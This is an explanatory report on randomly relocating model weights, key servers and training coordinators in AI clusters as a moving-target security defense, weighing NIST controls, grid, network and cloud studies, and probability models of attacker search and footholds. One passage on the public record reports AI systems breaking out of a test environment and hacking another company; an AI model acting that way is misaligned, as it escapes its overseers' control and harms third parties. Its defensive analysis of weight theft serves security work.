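# Randomly relocating model weights and training coordinators in AI clusters as a security defense

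## What relocation is meant to protect in an AI cluster

Moving-target defense is a family of computer-security techniques in which a defender repeatedly changes a system's location, address or configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Most computer systems rarely change in these ways, and a server may keep the same address, software and job for months. An intruder can therefore spend weeks learning where things are before accessing anything valuable. If the defender changes the system during that time, the intruder has to repeat some of the work.

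Relocation is the form of moving-target defense that moves a function and its secrets from one machine to another, often at random. Engineers have proposed it for the controllers that run power grids and computer networks. An AI company could also relocate a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or the coordinator of a training run. A shorter relocation period (the time between two moves) gives an attacker less time on the right machine but requires the operator to make more moves.

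### Kinds of moving-target defense and the NIST controls

A defender can change more than a function's location. Giving a function a new network address or name without moving it takes little effort and makes an attacker's list of targets outdated, but it does nothing about an attacker who is already on the machine. A defender can also swap the operating system or application underneath a function, since the new software may not have the old software's flaws. The layout of data can change too. *CloakLM* (2026) describes a way to obscure how a model's weights are arranged in a chip's memory, which makes a stolen copy of that memory harder to turn back into a working model.

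The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes relocation in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from which federal agencies choose protections for their systems. Under control SC-30(3), reproduced online in myctrl.tools' *SC-30(3) Change Processing And Storage Locations*, an organisation changes the location of whatever processing or storage it names, either on a schedule it sets or "at random time intervals". NIST argues that unchanging, uniform systems are easy to attack, and that moving them leaves attackers unsure where to aim and gives them more work. Moving them also raises the chance that attackers expose their methods while looking for the asset, though the defender benefits from this only if someone is watching the machines the attackers search.

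SC-30(3) extends SC-30, a broader control on concealment and misdirection. According to NIST's guidance for SC-30, available in Open Security Architecture's *SC-30 Concealment and Misdirection*, such techniques may add complexity and management overhead. Neither text includes a figure for how much harder relocation makes an attack.

A related NIST document, Special Publication 800-172, contains extra requirements for contractors and other outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information and expect highly capable attackers. The 2021 edition treated relocation broadly. According to the paraphrase in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.5e*, an organisation could meet the requirement by moving functions, changing addresses or network layout, or splitting a data set across several machines. The public draft of the next edition, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements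 for Protecting CUI* (2025), narrowed the requirement to changing processing and storage locations, numbered it 03.13.05E and gave it the same wording as SC-30(3).

NIST released the final edition, Pillitteri and Ross's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), on 13 May 2026. It replaces the 2021 edition. The requirement on decoys has the same number in a vendor's guide to the final edition, Petronella Tech's *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final* (2026), as it had in the draft, so the relocation requirement has probably kept its number too. According to the guide, the requirements are binding only when a federal agency selects them and writes them into a contract, so an AI company without such a contract doesn't have to follow them.

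In the draft, NIST labels each requirement with the strategies it serves. It labels relocation as serving damage limitation and resilience under attack, although it also lists pre-empting attacks among relocation's possible effects. Relocation lacks the label for penetration-resistant architecture, which NIST gives to the requirements on randomness, concealment and mixing different technologies. This fits the technique, which is most useful when an intruder is already inside the network and looking around.

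### Inside an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of servers that train or run AI models together. Each server, or node, usually contains several accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips that do the heavy arithmetic, along with an ordinary processor, memory and disks. A fast internal network links the nodes because accelerators working on the same model constantly exchange intermediate results. Separate storage systems hold the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at a given moment. Software called an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns jobs to nodes and can restart them elsewhere when a machine fails. Clusters therefore already move work between nodes routinely, and random relocation would use the same operation for security.

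An AI cluster holds sensitive material in several places. The finished weights are stored as very large files, which a careful operator encrypts. A key server holds the decryption keys and releases them to machines with permission to load the model. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, hold the weights in accelerator memory. Unless the hardware has special protections, the weights there are unencrypted, because the chips need the actual numbers to compute with.

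A training run adds a different kind of target, the training coordinator. This is the process or server that tells the machines in the run when to start, which machines to communicate with and which checkpoint to resume from. It need not hold any weights, but it is valuable to an attacker because the other machines trust it, and thousands of accelerators may act on what it sends.

### How many nodes hold the secret

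The assumption behind relocation, that a cluster has one valuable machine among many ordinary ones, is mostly wrong for a large model that serves the public.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2,000 gigabytes of weights. If an accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory and a node has eight accelerators, the node has 1,600 gigabytes, so each copy of the model needs at least two nodes. At two nodes per copy, a company that runs fifty copies to keep up with demand has parts of the weights on a hundred nodes. If it moves one copy to new machines, ninety-eight of the old nodes still hold the same weights. If the company compresses the model to one byte per parameter, each copy fits on one node. An attacker then needs only one of the fifty nodes to get all the weights, and every further copy improves the attacker's odds.

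Real deployments are more scattered than this example. Inference runs on rented accelerators, in shared data centres and across distant regions, as *CloakLM* points out, and it uses checkpoints that stay unchanged over millions of requests. That stability matters as much as the number of copies, because an attacker who takes half of the weights from one node on Monday can take the other half from a different node on Friday and combine them. Relocation makes an attacker's knowledge of where the weights are go out of date, but it doesn't make the weights themselves any less useful.

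The single-node picture fits a key server much better. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, so it fits in a single network message, and an operator can keep it on one machine, perhaps with a standby. Relocating the key server therefore moves very little data. But it is an incomplete defense, because a stolen key still decrypts any files it matches until the operator re-encrypts them under a new key. It also doesn't stop a thief who has reached an inference server, because that thief doesn't need the key.

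Relocation suits a weight store only partly. An operator can confine the master files to a few storage nodes, which makes their location worth hiding, but each move means copying terabytes. Relocation suits the training coordinator best, because a run commonly has one coordinator at a time and the coordinator has little data of its own. However, every worker in the run has to know where to find the coordinator, so the operator must tell thousands of machines the new location while hiding it from an intruder who may control one of them.

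Whether relocation would protect "the model" is therefore a separate question for each component. Randomly moving the key server or the master files could make sense in a cluster where moving the inference fleet would achieve very little. But the weights would still be only as safe as they are on the inference fleet, since a thief can choose the easier route.

### Theft, tampering and interruption

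An attacker who reaches one of these machines can steal secrets, tamper with the model or the run, or interrupt the work. Security engineers call these losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Pillitteri and Ross name all three as concerns of the current SP 800-172, whereas the 2021 edition, according to Petronella Tech, dealt only with confidentiality. The differences between these harms matter for relocation because the operator can undo some more fully than others.

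Theft of model weights cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once people have downloaded weights that a company released on purpose, nobody can recall every copy, and the same is true of stolen weights. A thief can use them immediately, and according to *CloakLM*, a competitor could serve or adapt the model at negligible marginal cost. The original developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The damage can also go beyond business, because many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights. Someone with the file could remove those safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the reasons for protecting weights in hardware.

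Interruption is far easier to repair. If an attacker stops the coordinator of a run on 10,000 accelerators and the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, the run loses on average half an hour of work, or 5,000 accelerator-hours, plus the time to restart. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the lost work costs $15,000. Losses would grow quickly if the attacker could repeat this every day, but moving the coordinator out of the attacker's reach would prevent that.

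If an attacker alters a stored model or feeds a training run false instructions, an operator who notices the change and knows when it happened can go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work since then. A subtle change that nobody notices can pass into every later checkpoint and into the product. Moving the coordinator to a new node would not remove the change, and could carry it along if the operator copies the altered state. Digital signatures on the files are a better tool because they reveal unauthorised changes, and NIST has a separate requirement for such cryptographic checks.

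Relocation is most clearly useful against an attacker who needs lasting control, such as one who wants to keep disrupting a training run or steer it over weeks. Against a thief, it has to work before the weights are fully copied, because it can't protect anything already sent out of the building.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It noted other security breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

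News coverage from later in 2026 describes related attacks but does not report stolen weights. In November, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attackers had taken users' prompts from three companies that host AI models. The theft is relevant because it lasted months, and a moving-target defense aims to prevent such long, undisturbed access. In July, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating how its own AI systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company.

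Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported in September that American companies and officials had also grown more worried about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Distillation can copy much of what a model can do without access to the machine that holds it. The rival sends the model questions as any customer would, or buys other people's conversations with it. Relocation does not affect this, however short the relocation period.

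The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, that others have made no public security commitment, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. That delay is one reason an operator might consider relocation, which could run largely on machines and software already in the cluster.

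With no documented theft to study, nobody can say from experience whether a thief would target the key server, the stored files or an inference node, or how long the thief would need to stay there. Any estimate of what relocation would prevent therefore has to rely on assumptions about the attacker, or on tests from fields where engineers have already tried relocation.

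## Where relocation has been tried: grid controllers, network controllers and cloud servers

Power grids change slowly, which makes them good candidates for moving-target defense. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues recount in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) that intruders spent months gathering operational details before the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Researchers have since proposed many ways of changing a grid so that such details go out of date. Very few of these schemes move a controller from one machine to another, and tests of those few have mostly measured whether a network keeps working under attack, not whether a thief can copy a secret.

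### What grid defenses change

Lakshminarayana and colleagues sort 25 works by what the defender changes. In 17, the defender changes the physical grid. In five, the defender changes the communication network or adds imitation devices to it, and in three, the defender varies machine-learning models so that an attacker can't tailor an input to any one of them. The defender doesn't relocate the control centre in any of the 25.

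Fourteen of the seventeen physical schemes adjust the reactance of power lines (their opposition to alternating current), which operators can do with devices attached directly to the lines. These adjustments are meant to expose false data injection, an attack in which an intruder alters the meter readings that reach the control centre.

The intruder needs to know the grid well for this to work. In simplified form, a control centre estimates the state of the grid, x, from meter readings z = Hx, where the matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the reactance of its lines. An intruder who knows H can pick a false change c and add Hc to the readings. The control centre then receives H(x + c), which is exactly what the meters would show if the grid were in state x + c, so the software that checks for bad data raises no alarm. If the operator has changed the reactances since the intruder learned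 H, the true matrix is now H′ and the control centre receives H′x + Hc. Unless Hc also fits the new matrix, no possible state would produce those readings, and the software can flag them.

To guarantee that operators can catch every possible false change, a grid needs at least twice as many lines and twice as many meters as state variables. Most real grids have too few, so their operators could catch only some of the attacks. Changing the reactances also costs money, because it moves the grid away from its cheapest settings and increases power losses. To reduce that cost, some researchers change the reactances only when a machine-learning detector raises an alarm, and use the change to check whether the alarm is real.

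This work supports the general idea that an attacker's knowledge can become outdated. But it deals with tampering, and its defense works by exposing false readings. A thief who copies a file of model weights sends no false readings, so a similar check would not detect the theft.

The network schemes rotate the address of a gateway, shift traffic between routes, or surround real devices with imitations. One industrial computer can run more than 200 of these imitations. Lakshminarayana and colleagues criticise research on the network schemes for testing only simple attacks, such as flooding a single point with traffic, and for not analysing the results enough.

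The two kinds of scheme need very different timing. According to one analysis in the survey, changing reactances every few hours is enough, because an intruder needs about that long to learn the grid from its measurements. *A Survey of Software-Defined Smart Grid Networks* (Agnew, Boamah and McNair, 2023) describes a simulated grid network under a flooding attack, where switching routes every five seconds worked best. A flood does damage as soon as it arrives, so the defender has to react thousands of times faster. No single relocation period is right for every attack, and a period that works in one of these fields is weak evidence for the period an AI cluster would need.

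### Moving a network controller between hosts

The schemes that relocate a controller come from software-defined networking. In these networks, a central program called the controller decides where to send traffic and installs rules in the switches, whereas in an ordinary network each switch decides for itself. Some researchers want to run power grids' communication networks this way. The controller would direct messages between substations, not operate the power equipment, but an attacker who took it over could still cut off or redirect the messages that operators depend on.

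Of the systems in this literature, the network controller most resembles a training coordinator, because both hold little data and the many machines that take instructions from them must be able to keep finding them.

*Towards Proactive SDN-Controller Attack and Failure Resilience* (Azab and Fortes, 2017) describes a system that aims to protect a network controller from attacks on its host machine. The system runs the controller in a Linux container, which isolates a program from the rest of its host. It saves the running controller's state, sends it to another host and resumes the controller there. From experiments and simulations, Azab and Fortes concluded that frequent moves minimised the chance of a successful attack or failure, with little or no effect on network performance.

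This approach works best against an attacker who controls the host but hasn't yet got into the container. Once the attacker has altered the controller, moving it could carry the alteration to the new host, and the same could happen with a training coordinator.

Azab, Samir and Samir (2022), in *MystifY*, built a more elaborate system for software-defined grid networks. It has three parts:

1. An algorithm that takes account of the grid's layout picks the most suitable place for the controller. Placement matters in a large grid because switches far from the controller wait longer for instructions.
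2. The system moves the controller between hosts with different configurations. An attack that exploits a flaw in one host's software may fail on the next.
3. The system shifts work between several controllers over time. This improves reliability and helps the operator to detect and avoid a controller that an intruder has taken over.

An AI company would have trouble copying the second part. Nodes in a training cluster usually have the same chips, drivers and system software, because a mixture would slow the run and make faults harder to trace. An attacker who can break into one node can therefore probably break into the next the same way. The company could keep a small pool of varied machines for its training coordinator or key server, but it would then have to maintain several kinds of system.

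The first part also has a security drawback. The more selective an operator is about location, the fewer options remain, and an attacker who understands the algorithm may be able to predict the choice.

According to Agnew and colleagues, MystifY reduced the success rate of various attacks in testbed experiments and had a negligible effect on delay, packet loss and throughput, but they give no figures. They say the system regularly changes the controller's network addresses or ports, whereas Azab and colleagues say it moves the controller between hosts. Changing addresses doesn't dislodge an attacker from the host, so if most of the measured benefit came from those changes, the tests would be weak evidence for relocation.

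*SD-CPC* (Samir, Azab and Samir, 2021) describes an earlier system from the same group that treats the placement of controllers as a stochastic game. In such a game, the players' choices and chance together determine the situation at the start of each new round. The attacker chooses where to strike, and the defender chooses where to put the controllers and gives them new addresses when they move.

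Agnew and colleagues describe simulations in which the attacker targeted the most vulnerable parts of the network and the defender moved the controllers in response. The method worked particularly well against attackers who targeted the controller's location or flaws in its software, and it had little effect on performance. These results depend on the attacker doing something the defender can respond to. Someone who wants to steal model weights has good reason to avoid detection until the copying starts, and may prefer a well-placed part of the network to an obviously vulnerable one.

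Moving a controller also doesn't fix flaws in its software, because the same program runs on the new host. The attacker has to find the controller again but can then use the same exploit, so the benefit depends heavily on how long the search takes.

Tests of these controllers mainly concern availability and tampering. A network operator wants the controller to keep running and send only legitimate instructions. None of the reported results measures how often an attacker copied a secret from the controller before it moved.

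### Decoy controllers that stay in place

Decoys can also make a controller hard to find. Hyder and Ismail (2019), in *Distributed Shadow Controllers based Moving Target Defense Framework for Control Plane Security*, left the real controllers in place and added decoys called shadow controllers. An intrusion detector watches for scans, the probes attackers send to discover which machines are on a network and what they run. When it detects a scan of a real controller, the system picks the next decoy in a fixed rotation to answer instead. The decoy's answer carries the address of the controller the attacker probed, so the attacker has no obvious sign of the switch.

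Hyder and Ismail built a simulated network on one server, with three real controllers and between two and seven decoys. An attacking machine on the network ran a standard scanning tool up to 2,000 times, and they counted how often a scan correctly identified a real controller.

| Number of scans | No decoys | Two decoys | Seven decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 18% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 98.1% | 20.6% | 18.1% |

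Two decoys gave nearly all the benefit. Adding five more lowered the attacker's success rate by only about three percentage points, and each decoy needed two processors, 2 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk space. The scans that succeeded were probably those the intrusion detector missed, in which case extra decoys couldn't have helped much. The experiment therefore seems to measure the quality of the detector more than the value of variety.

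The 18% success rate per scan also understates the risk, because attackers can scan repeatedly. If the scans were independent, five would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, although the attacker would still have to work out which answer was correct. Instead of scanning, an intruder could watch which machine the switches communicate with. An intruder on a worker node in an AI cluster could look for the training coordinator in the same way.

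Even so, the experiment gives operators considering relocation a useful baseline. It greatly reduced successful scans without copying state or interrupting connections. Relocation would have to do better than that against attackers who are still searching to justify its extra overhead. It has a clearer advantage against an attacker who has already found the right machine, because a decoy does not remove that attacker's access.

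### Backup control centres and rebuilt copies

Lakshminarayana and colleagues call moving-target defense a likely candidate for future adoption by grid operators, which suggests few use it now. One explanation is the cost described in their survey. An operator who keeps changing reactances pays for it every day, including days without an attack, and in most grids still can't catch every false reading. Engineers also design substation networks for fixed purposes and predictable behaviour, so operators who value that predictability will be wary of random changes, particularly if a failed change could interrupt the power supply.

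Grid operators already keep a second place to run the grid from. Reliability rules in North America require the main operators to have backup arrangements and to be able to switch to them within two hours of losing their primary control centre. These arrangements exist for fires, storms and equipment failures as well as attacks. A backup centre normally stays at one site, so an attacker who learns about both centres can prepare for both. These arrangements show that operators can move control of a grid when they have to, but not that moving it at random would improve security.

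Spire, a control system from Johns Hopkins University, runs several copies of the control server at once and acts on a command only when enough of them agree, so an attacker who controls one copy can't issue commands alone. Spire also takes each copy offline in turn and rebuilds it from clean software, which removes an intruder's foothold even if nobody has noticed it. The system needs 3f + 2k + 1 copies to withstand f compromised copies while k others are offline for rebuilding, or six copies when f and k are both one.

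In a 2017 red-team exercise, professional attackers took control of a conventional commercial system but failed to disrupt Spire. This is stronger evidence than most of the moving-target literature offers, because the human attackers could change their approach when something didn't work. However, the result reflects Spire's whole design, including its network protections, so the exercise doesn't isolate the value of periodic rebuilding.

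Spire protects against tampering and interruption, but its extra copies make it a poor fit for protecting secrets. For a training coordinator, however, periodic rebuilding may be more useful than relocation. An operator could combine the two by moving the coordinator only to nodes that have just started from clean software, so that an intruder would lose the old foothold and not already have one on the new node.

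### Moving cloud servers away from floods

Cloud companies have more practice than grid operators at moving running software. They rent out virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers, and can move one to different hardware while it keeps running. This makes virtual machines convenient for testing relocation.

Debroy, Calyam and colleagues used such moves against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic until it can no longer serve its users (*Frequency-Minimal Utility-Maximal Moving Target Defense Against DDoS in SDN-Based Systems*, 2020). Their test application delivered news articles and video on GENI, a US network for such experiments. The system moved the application at intervals as a precaution, and moved it again if a flood began.

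Debroy and colleagues calculated how often an application should move between servers. Moving too often wastes computing resources, while moving too rarely gives an attack time to succeed. They assumed that each server alternates between periods of attack and calm, whose lengths vary randomly around an average. The application has to move more often when a server spends more time under attack.

In the best cases, this method reduced the success rate of attacks by more than 40% compared with moving at fixed intervals between identical machines. Both methods relocate, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of relocating over staying put. Choosing better destinations also contributed to the results. In one version of the test, Debroy and colleagues assumed 20% of the available machines were immune to the attack, and the system favoured machines with a good record.

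The study also tested relocation after an attack had started. Ten volunteers watched a video stream during a flooding attack and rated its quality before, during and after the move. Ratings were highest, and returned to their pre-attack level, when a quick rule picked the cheapest machine. A slower method that weighed cost, delay and security scored worse because viewers waited longer for the service to recover. A defender responding to an attack may therefore do better to move quickly to an adequate machine than to spend time finding the best one.

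The attackers could notice a move because the old server answered faster and dropped fewer packets once the legitimate users had left. From this they could tell that they had found something worth protecting. Debroy and colleagues hid the change by sending imitation user traffic to the old server. Imitating about 300 users used much less processing power than a server under attack does, but above about 1,000 users this advantage could disappear.

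The design also depends on a network controller that doesn't move. The controller redirects users to the new server and tracks every machine in the pool, so an attacker who took it over would know where the application was after each move. Any relocation scheme for an AI cluster would need a similar controller, and the operator would have to protect it by some means other than relocation.

Floods are a favourable case for relocation because the attacker has to keep sending traffic to the right place, so a move restores service to users. The experiments are relevant to an AI company that wants to keep a training coordinator or a public service running. They provide almost no evidence about theft, because a flood doesn't involve copying anything.

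### Moving cloud servers to protect data

Nguyen, Samanta and Debroy studied attacks closer to theft in *Analyzing Moving Target Defense for Resilient Campus Private Cloud*. They modelled a City University of New York cloud that handles research data, and used a smaller copy of the network to test attacks on the data's confidentiality and integrity.

One study used ten known software vulnerabilities and randomly gave each virtual machine one of five configurations. Each configuration set where an attacker could reach the machine from, what level of access the attacker had, and whether an attack required a user to do something. An exploit succeeded only if the configuration met its requirements.

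Without migration, 13 of 50 attacks exploited the database server, compared with 2 of 50 when the servers moved between two candidate machines. To complete the attack, an attacker also had to break into an application server. The overall success rate fell from 12% to 1.9% with migration. For an email server, it fell from 5% to 0.5%.

These reductions are large, but the sample is small. Two successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The outcome also depended on whether the exploit matched the configuration, so the variety of configurations may have helped as much as the movement. As with MystifY, a cluster of identical nodes would lose that part of the benefit.

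Nguyen and colleagues also calculated that moving a file server between five machines lowers an attack's chance of success from 0.13 to 0.005. Most of this drop comes from multiplying the chance by one fifth at each of two steps, as if the attacker had to guess the right machine each time. This assumption alone makes the attack 25 times less likely to succeed. An attacker who can check all five machines before the next move doesn't have to guess. In the same model, without migration, an attacker who was already inside the cloud could skip the first two steps, which raised the chance of success from 0.13 to 0.52.

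Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses*, tested defenses against an attack that spreads from machine to machine and sends data out. Of all the attacks in these experiments, this one most resembles the theft of model weights by an intruder who starts elsewhere in the cluster. Their software automatically built the test networks, installed the defenses and collected the data. They measured how well the defenses worked against the attack and how much they interfered with the network's ordinary work. Many other tests of moving-target defense treat this interference only briefly.

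Taylor and colleagues tested two network defenses and found that they differed in both benefits and drawbacks. Network defenses generally change addresses or routes and leave the data where it is, so the experiments don't show that relocating the data would have stopped the attack. They are still a good template for testing relocation in an AI cluster, because they included an attacker that spreads and measured how much the defenses hindered normal work.

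### Nomad and leaks between neighbours

The most detailed study of relocation as a protection for secrets is *Nomad* (Moon, Sekar and Reiter, 2015). Cloud companies often run virtual machines from different customers on the same hardware. A malicious customer can rent a machine, end up on the same hardware as a victim and work out the victim's encryption key bit by bit from side channels, which are unintended signals such as the timing of memory access. Nomad moves virtual machines so that no two customers share hardware for long.

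The defense has a precise condition:

K × Δ × D ≤ P

D is the time between rounds of moves, and Δ is the number of rounds for which leaked information stays useful. K measures how fast information leaks, and equals 1 in the basic case of one attacking machine next to one victim. P is the time an attacker needs to extract the whole secret or the time until the operator replaces it, whichever is shorter.

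Moon and colleagues use the example of a known attack that took six hours to extract a 457-bit key, or about 1.27 bits per minute. They suggest moves every 30 minutes and a window of ten rounds, or five hours. Even an attacker who stayed next to the victim for the whole window would get only about 380 bits of the key.

That protection lasts only if the operator changes the key. If the key stays the same, the attacker needs just one more hour next to the victim to get the remaining bits. An operator can replace an encryption key every few hours but not a model's weights, so a thief could combine pieces of the weights taken at different times. Migration could only slow the thief down by reducing the time spent next to the target.

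Copies make the problem worse. Moon and colleagues give an example in which a victim has two virtual machines and an attacker has three, over three rounds of moves. If the victim's machines hold different secrets and the attacker's machines work separately, at most two rounds' worth of information leaks. If the victim's machines are copies of each other and the attacker's machines share the information they collect, the total is six rounds' worth. A fleet of inference servers that all hold the same weights is in the second situation.

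In the study's simulated cloud of 20 physical machines and 20 customers, choosing moves at random could leak substantially more information than choosing them with Nomad's algorithm. Moon and colleagues call such naive methods potentially counterproductive. A likely reason is that random moves keep giving the victim new neighbours, any of whom might be the attacker. Nomad records which customers have been neighbours and chooses the moves that reduce total leakage most. It can plan moves for about 1,500 machines in roughly a minute.

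In the tests, a live move of a small virtual machine with 512 MB to 2 GB of memory took 0.89 to 1.47 seconds over an ordinary network. Websites handled almost as many requests with Nomad as without it, apart from some slower moments, and data-sorting jobs took about as long. A node full of model weights can hold hundreds of times more data than these machines, so the times don't apply to an AI cluster.

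Moon and colleagues also let customers exempt machines from moving. In the sorting test, each customer had one master machine that assigned work to four others, and every customer exempted the master because it had to stay available. The website tests likewise exempted the machine that distributed requests. These exempted machines most resemble a training coordinator, so the finding that applications tolerate relocation comes from tests that moved the workers but not the coordinator.

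Some of the side-channel attacks that Nomad was designed to stop can extract a key in two or three minutes. To keep up, Nomad would have to move machines every 30 seconds, which would hurt performance, so Moon and colleagues recommend adding other defenses. They also note that giving each customer separate hardware would remove the problem but cost more. An AI company that shares its machines with nobody already has this protection and would gain little from Nomad's version of relocation.

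Such a company would still face the danger of an intruder taking over one of its own machines, and relocation can make that danger worse. Moon and colleagues warn that constant migration may make a virtual machine more likely to land on a host where an attacker already controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. If the secret stayed on a clean machine, that attacker would have to find it, but random moves across the whole cluster will eventually bring it to the compromised host.

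## How moving the target changes the odds of compromise

Moving a secret at random can take it away from an attacker who was about to find it, or deliver it to one who was waiting. Elementary probability shows that the more likely outcome depends mostly on what the attacker already controls and how long the attack takes.

In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 nodes, one node runs a key server or a training coordinator. The operator either leaves this target where it is or regularly moves it to a node chosen at random, with every node equally likely, including the current one. The attacker can't see where it goes. The figures for this cluster are calculated, not measured, and real attackers may be able to find the new location, which would make relocation less effective.

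### Searching for the target

An attacker who doesn't know which node holds the target can check nodes one at a time. If the target stays in place, the attacker never has to check a node twice, so finding it among N nodes takes (N + 1)/2 checks on average, or about 500 for 1,000 nodes. If the operator randomly reselects the target's location before every check, each check has a 1 in N chance of success regardless of earlier checks, and the average rises to N, or 1,000 checks. Moving the target therefore increases the average number of checks by a factor of less than two.

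| Nodes checked | Chance of finding a fixed target | Chance if it moves before every check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95% |

No operator could move a server before every check. If the attacker starts just after a move and can make c checks between moves (up to a maximum of N), finding the target takes an average of N − (c − 1)/2 checks. At one check a minute, finding a fixed target takes a little over eight hours on average. Moving it hourly raises the average to about 16 hours, while moving it every 12 hours raises the average to less than 11. Daily moves don't help here, because the attacker can check every node in under 17 hours.

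*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight) found the same limit for defenses that change hidden features of a program, such as its memory layout. Changing the feature after every guess at most doubles the time an attacker needs to guess it. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) also gives a factor of two.

Hobson and colleagues argue that movement must be unpredictable, which requires many possible outcomes. They measure the number of outcomes in bits, with each extra bit doubling it. A choice among 1,000 nodes gives about 10 bits. Linux uses 13 to 28 bits when it randomises where parts of a program sit in memory. Evans and colleagues describe an attack that overcame 16 bits of randomisation in an average of 216 seconds. Checking a node takes longer than guessing a memory address, but 1,000 nodes is still a small number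 to search.

A longer search might also expose the attacker. Suppose each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The attacker then finds a fixed target 63% of the time and a constantly moving one 50% of the time. Raising the chance of an alarm to 1 in 100 cuts those figures to 10% and 9%, a much larger reduction than moving the target achieves.

An operator could instead move the detectors and leave the target in place. Qian, Fu and Zhu (2020), in *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense*, simulated this on a network of 20 nodes. The attacker scanned for detectors before each step, but the detectors could move while the attacker was acting. Reassigning the detectors' positions at every step lowered the attacker's success rate. Reassigning them every five steps raised it above the rate for detectors that never moved,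 because a move sometimes cleared a detector that was blocking the attacker's path. Qian and colleagues caution that this result may depend on where the attacker and the detectors started.

The moving detectors had almost no effect when the attacker started fewer than three steps from the target. That is a concern for an AI cluster, where the nodes in a training run need fast connections to one another and an intruder on one of them may already be close to the rest.

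Relocation does nothing against attackers who don't need to search for their target. Evans and colleagues found that changing a feature gives no advantage against an attack that doesn't depend on that feature, or against one that tricks the program into making the change on the attacker's behalf. In a cluster, a thief with a stolen password that works wherever the key server is running doesn't need to know which node that is. A thief could also send a request through a legitimate service that always has the current address.

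### Waiting for the target to arrive

An attacker who already controls a few nodes can wait for the target to move onto one of them, as Moon and colleagues warned. *Moving Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer, 2016) describes the same problem for an application that moves between operating systems.

Suppose the attacker has lasting footholds on k of the N nodes. A fixed target is on one of them with probability k/N. A moving target faces that risk in every relocation period, so the chance that it lands on a compromised node at least once in m periods is 1 − (1 − k/N)^m. If the attacker has footholds on 10 of 1,000 nodes, a fixed target has a 1% chance of being on a compromised node. A moving target has a 63% chance of landing on one within 100 periods and a 97% chance within 365. With daily moves, the chance reaches 50% after 69 days.

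The target spends an average of 1% of the year, or 3.65 days, on compromised nodes whether or not it moves. Without relocation, the operator has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing control for the whole year. With daily relocation, the operator will almost certainly lose control for a few scattered days.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the attacker needs. The table shows the attacker's chance of success within a year of daily moves, again with ten footholds.

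| Time needed on the target | Fixed target | Moving target, days must be consecutive | Moving target, scattered days add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1% | 97% | 97% |
| Two days | 1% | 3.5% | 88% |
| Three days | 1% | 0.04% | 71% |

An attacker who wants to steer a training run without interruption needs consecutive days, so relocation helps if the attack takes three or more relocation periods. A thief copying the weights piece by piece can use scattered days, so daily relocation brings the odds of success below 1% only if the theft takes at least ten days in total. Relocation makes an attacker who can steal a key in a single visit nearly a hundred times more likely to succeed over the year.

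These figures assume that nobody finds the footholds. If the operator's security team removed all ten after 30 days, the chance of a meeting would be 26%.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014) draw the same distinction between attacks that need continuous control and attacks in which separate periods of control add up. Data theft is their example of the second kind. They calculate that when an attacker's gain is proportional to the time in control, it depends only on the share of machines that are vulnerable.

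Okhravi and colleagues also used real machines to test attacks that need continuous control. An application moved at random among up to five operating systems, spending 40 to 60 seconds on each, and two known exploits worked against three of the five. The researchers ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each set-up. Adding more operating systems made the attacker more successful when the attack needed between 60 and 120 seconds of unbroken control, but less successful when it needed more than 120 seconds.

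A longer attack needs several vulnerable systems in a row, so it is less likely to succeed. The chance that the first system was vulnerable was 3/5. The application always moved to a different system, so the chance for each later one was 2/4. The chance of two vulnerable systems in a row was therefore 30%, and of three in a row 15%. In an AI cluster, a much smaller share of nodes would probably be compromised, so the odds would fall faster with each extra period. But one exploit might work on every node, because the nodes are nearly identical.

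Cleaning the machines as well reduced the attacker's success much more than moving the application alone. In another test, Okhravi and colleagues restored each system to its original state before the application could return to it. The attacker's success rate fell to zero for any goal that took longer than 60 seconds, even though the attacker relaunched the exploit every 20 to 60 seconds on average. The attacker could still take control for less than a minute at a time, which might be enough to steal a key.

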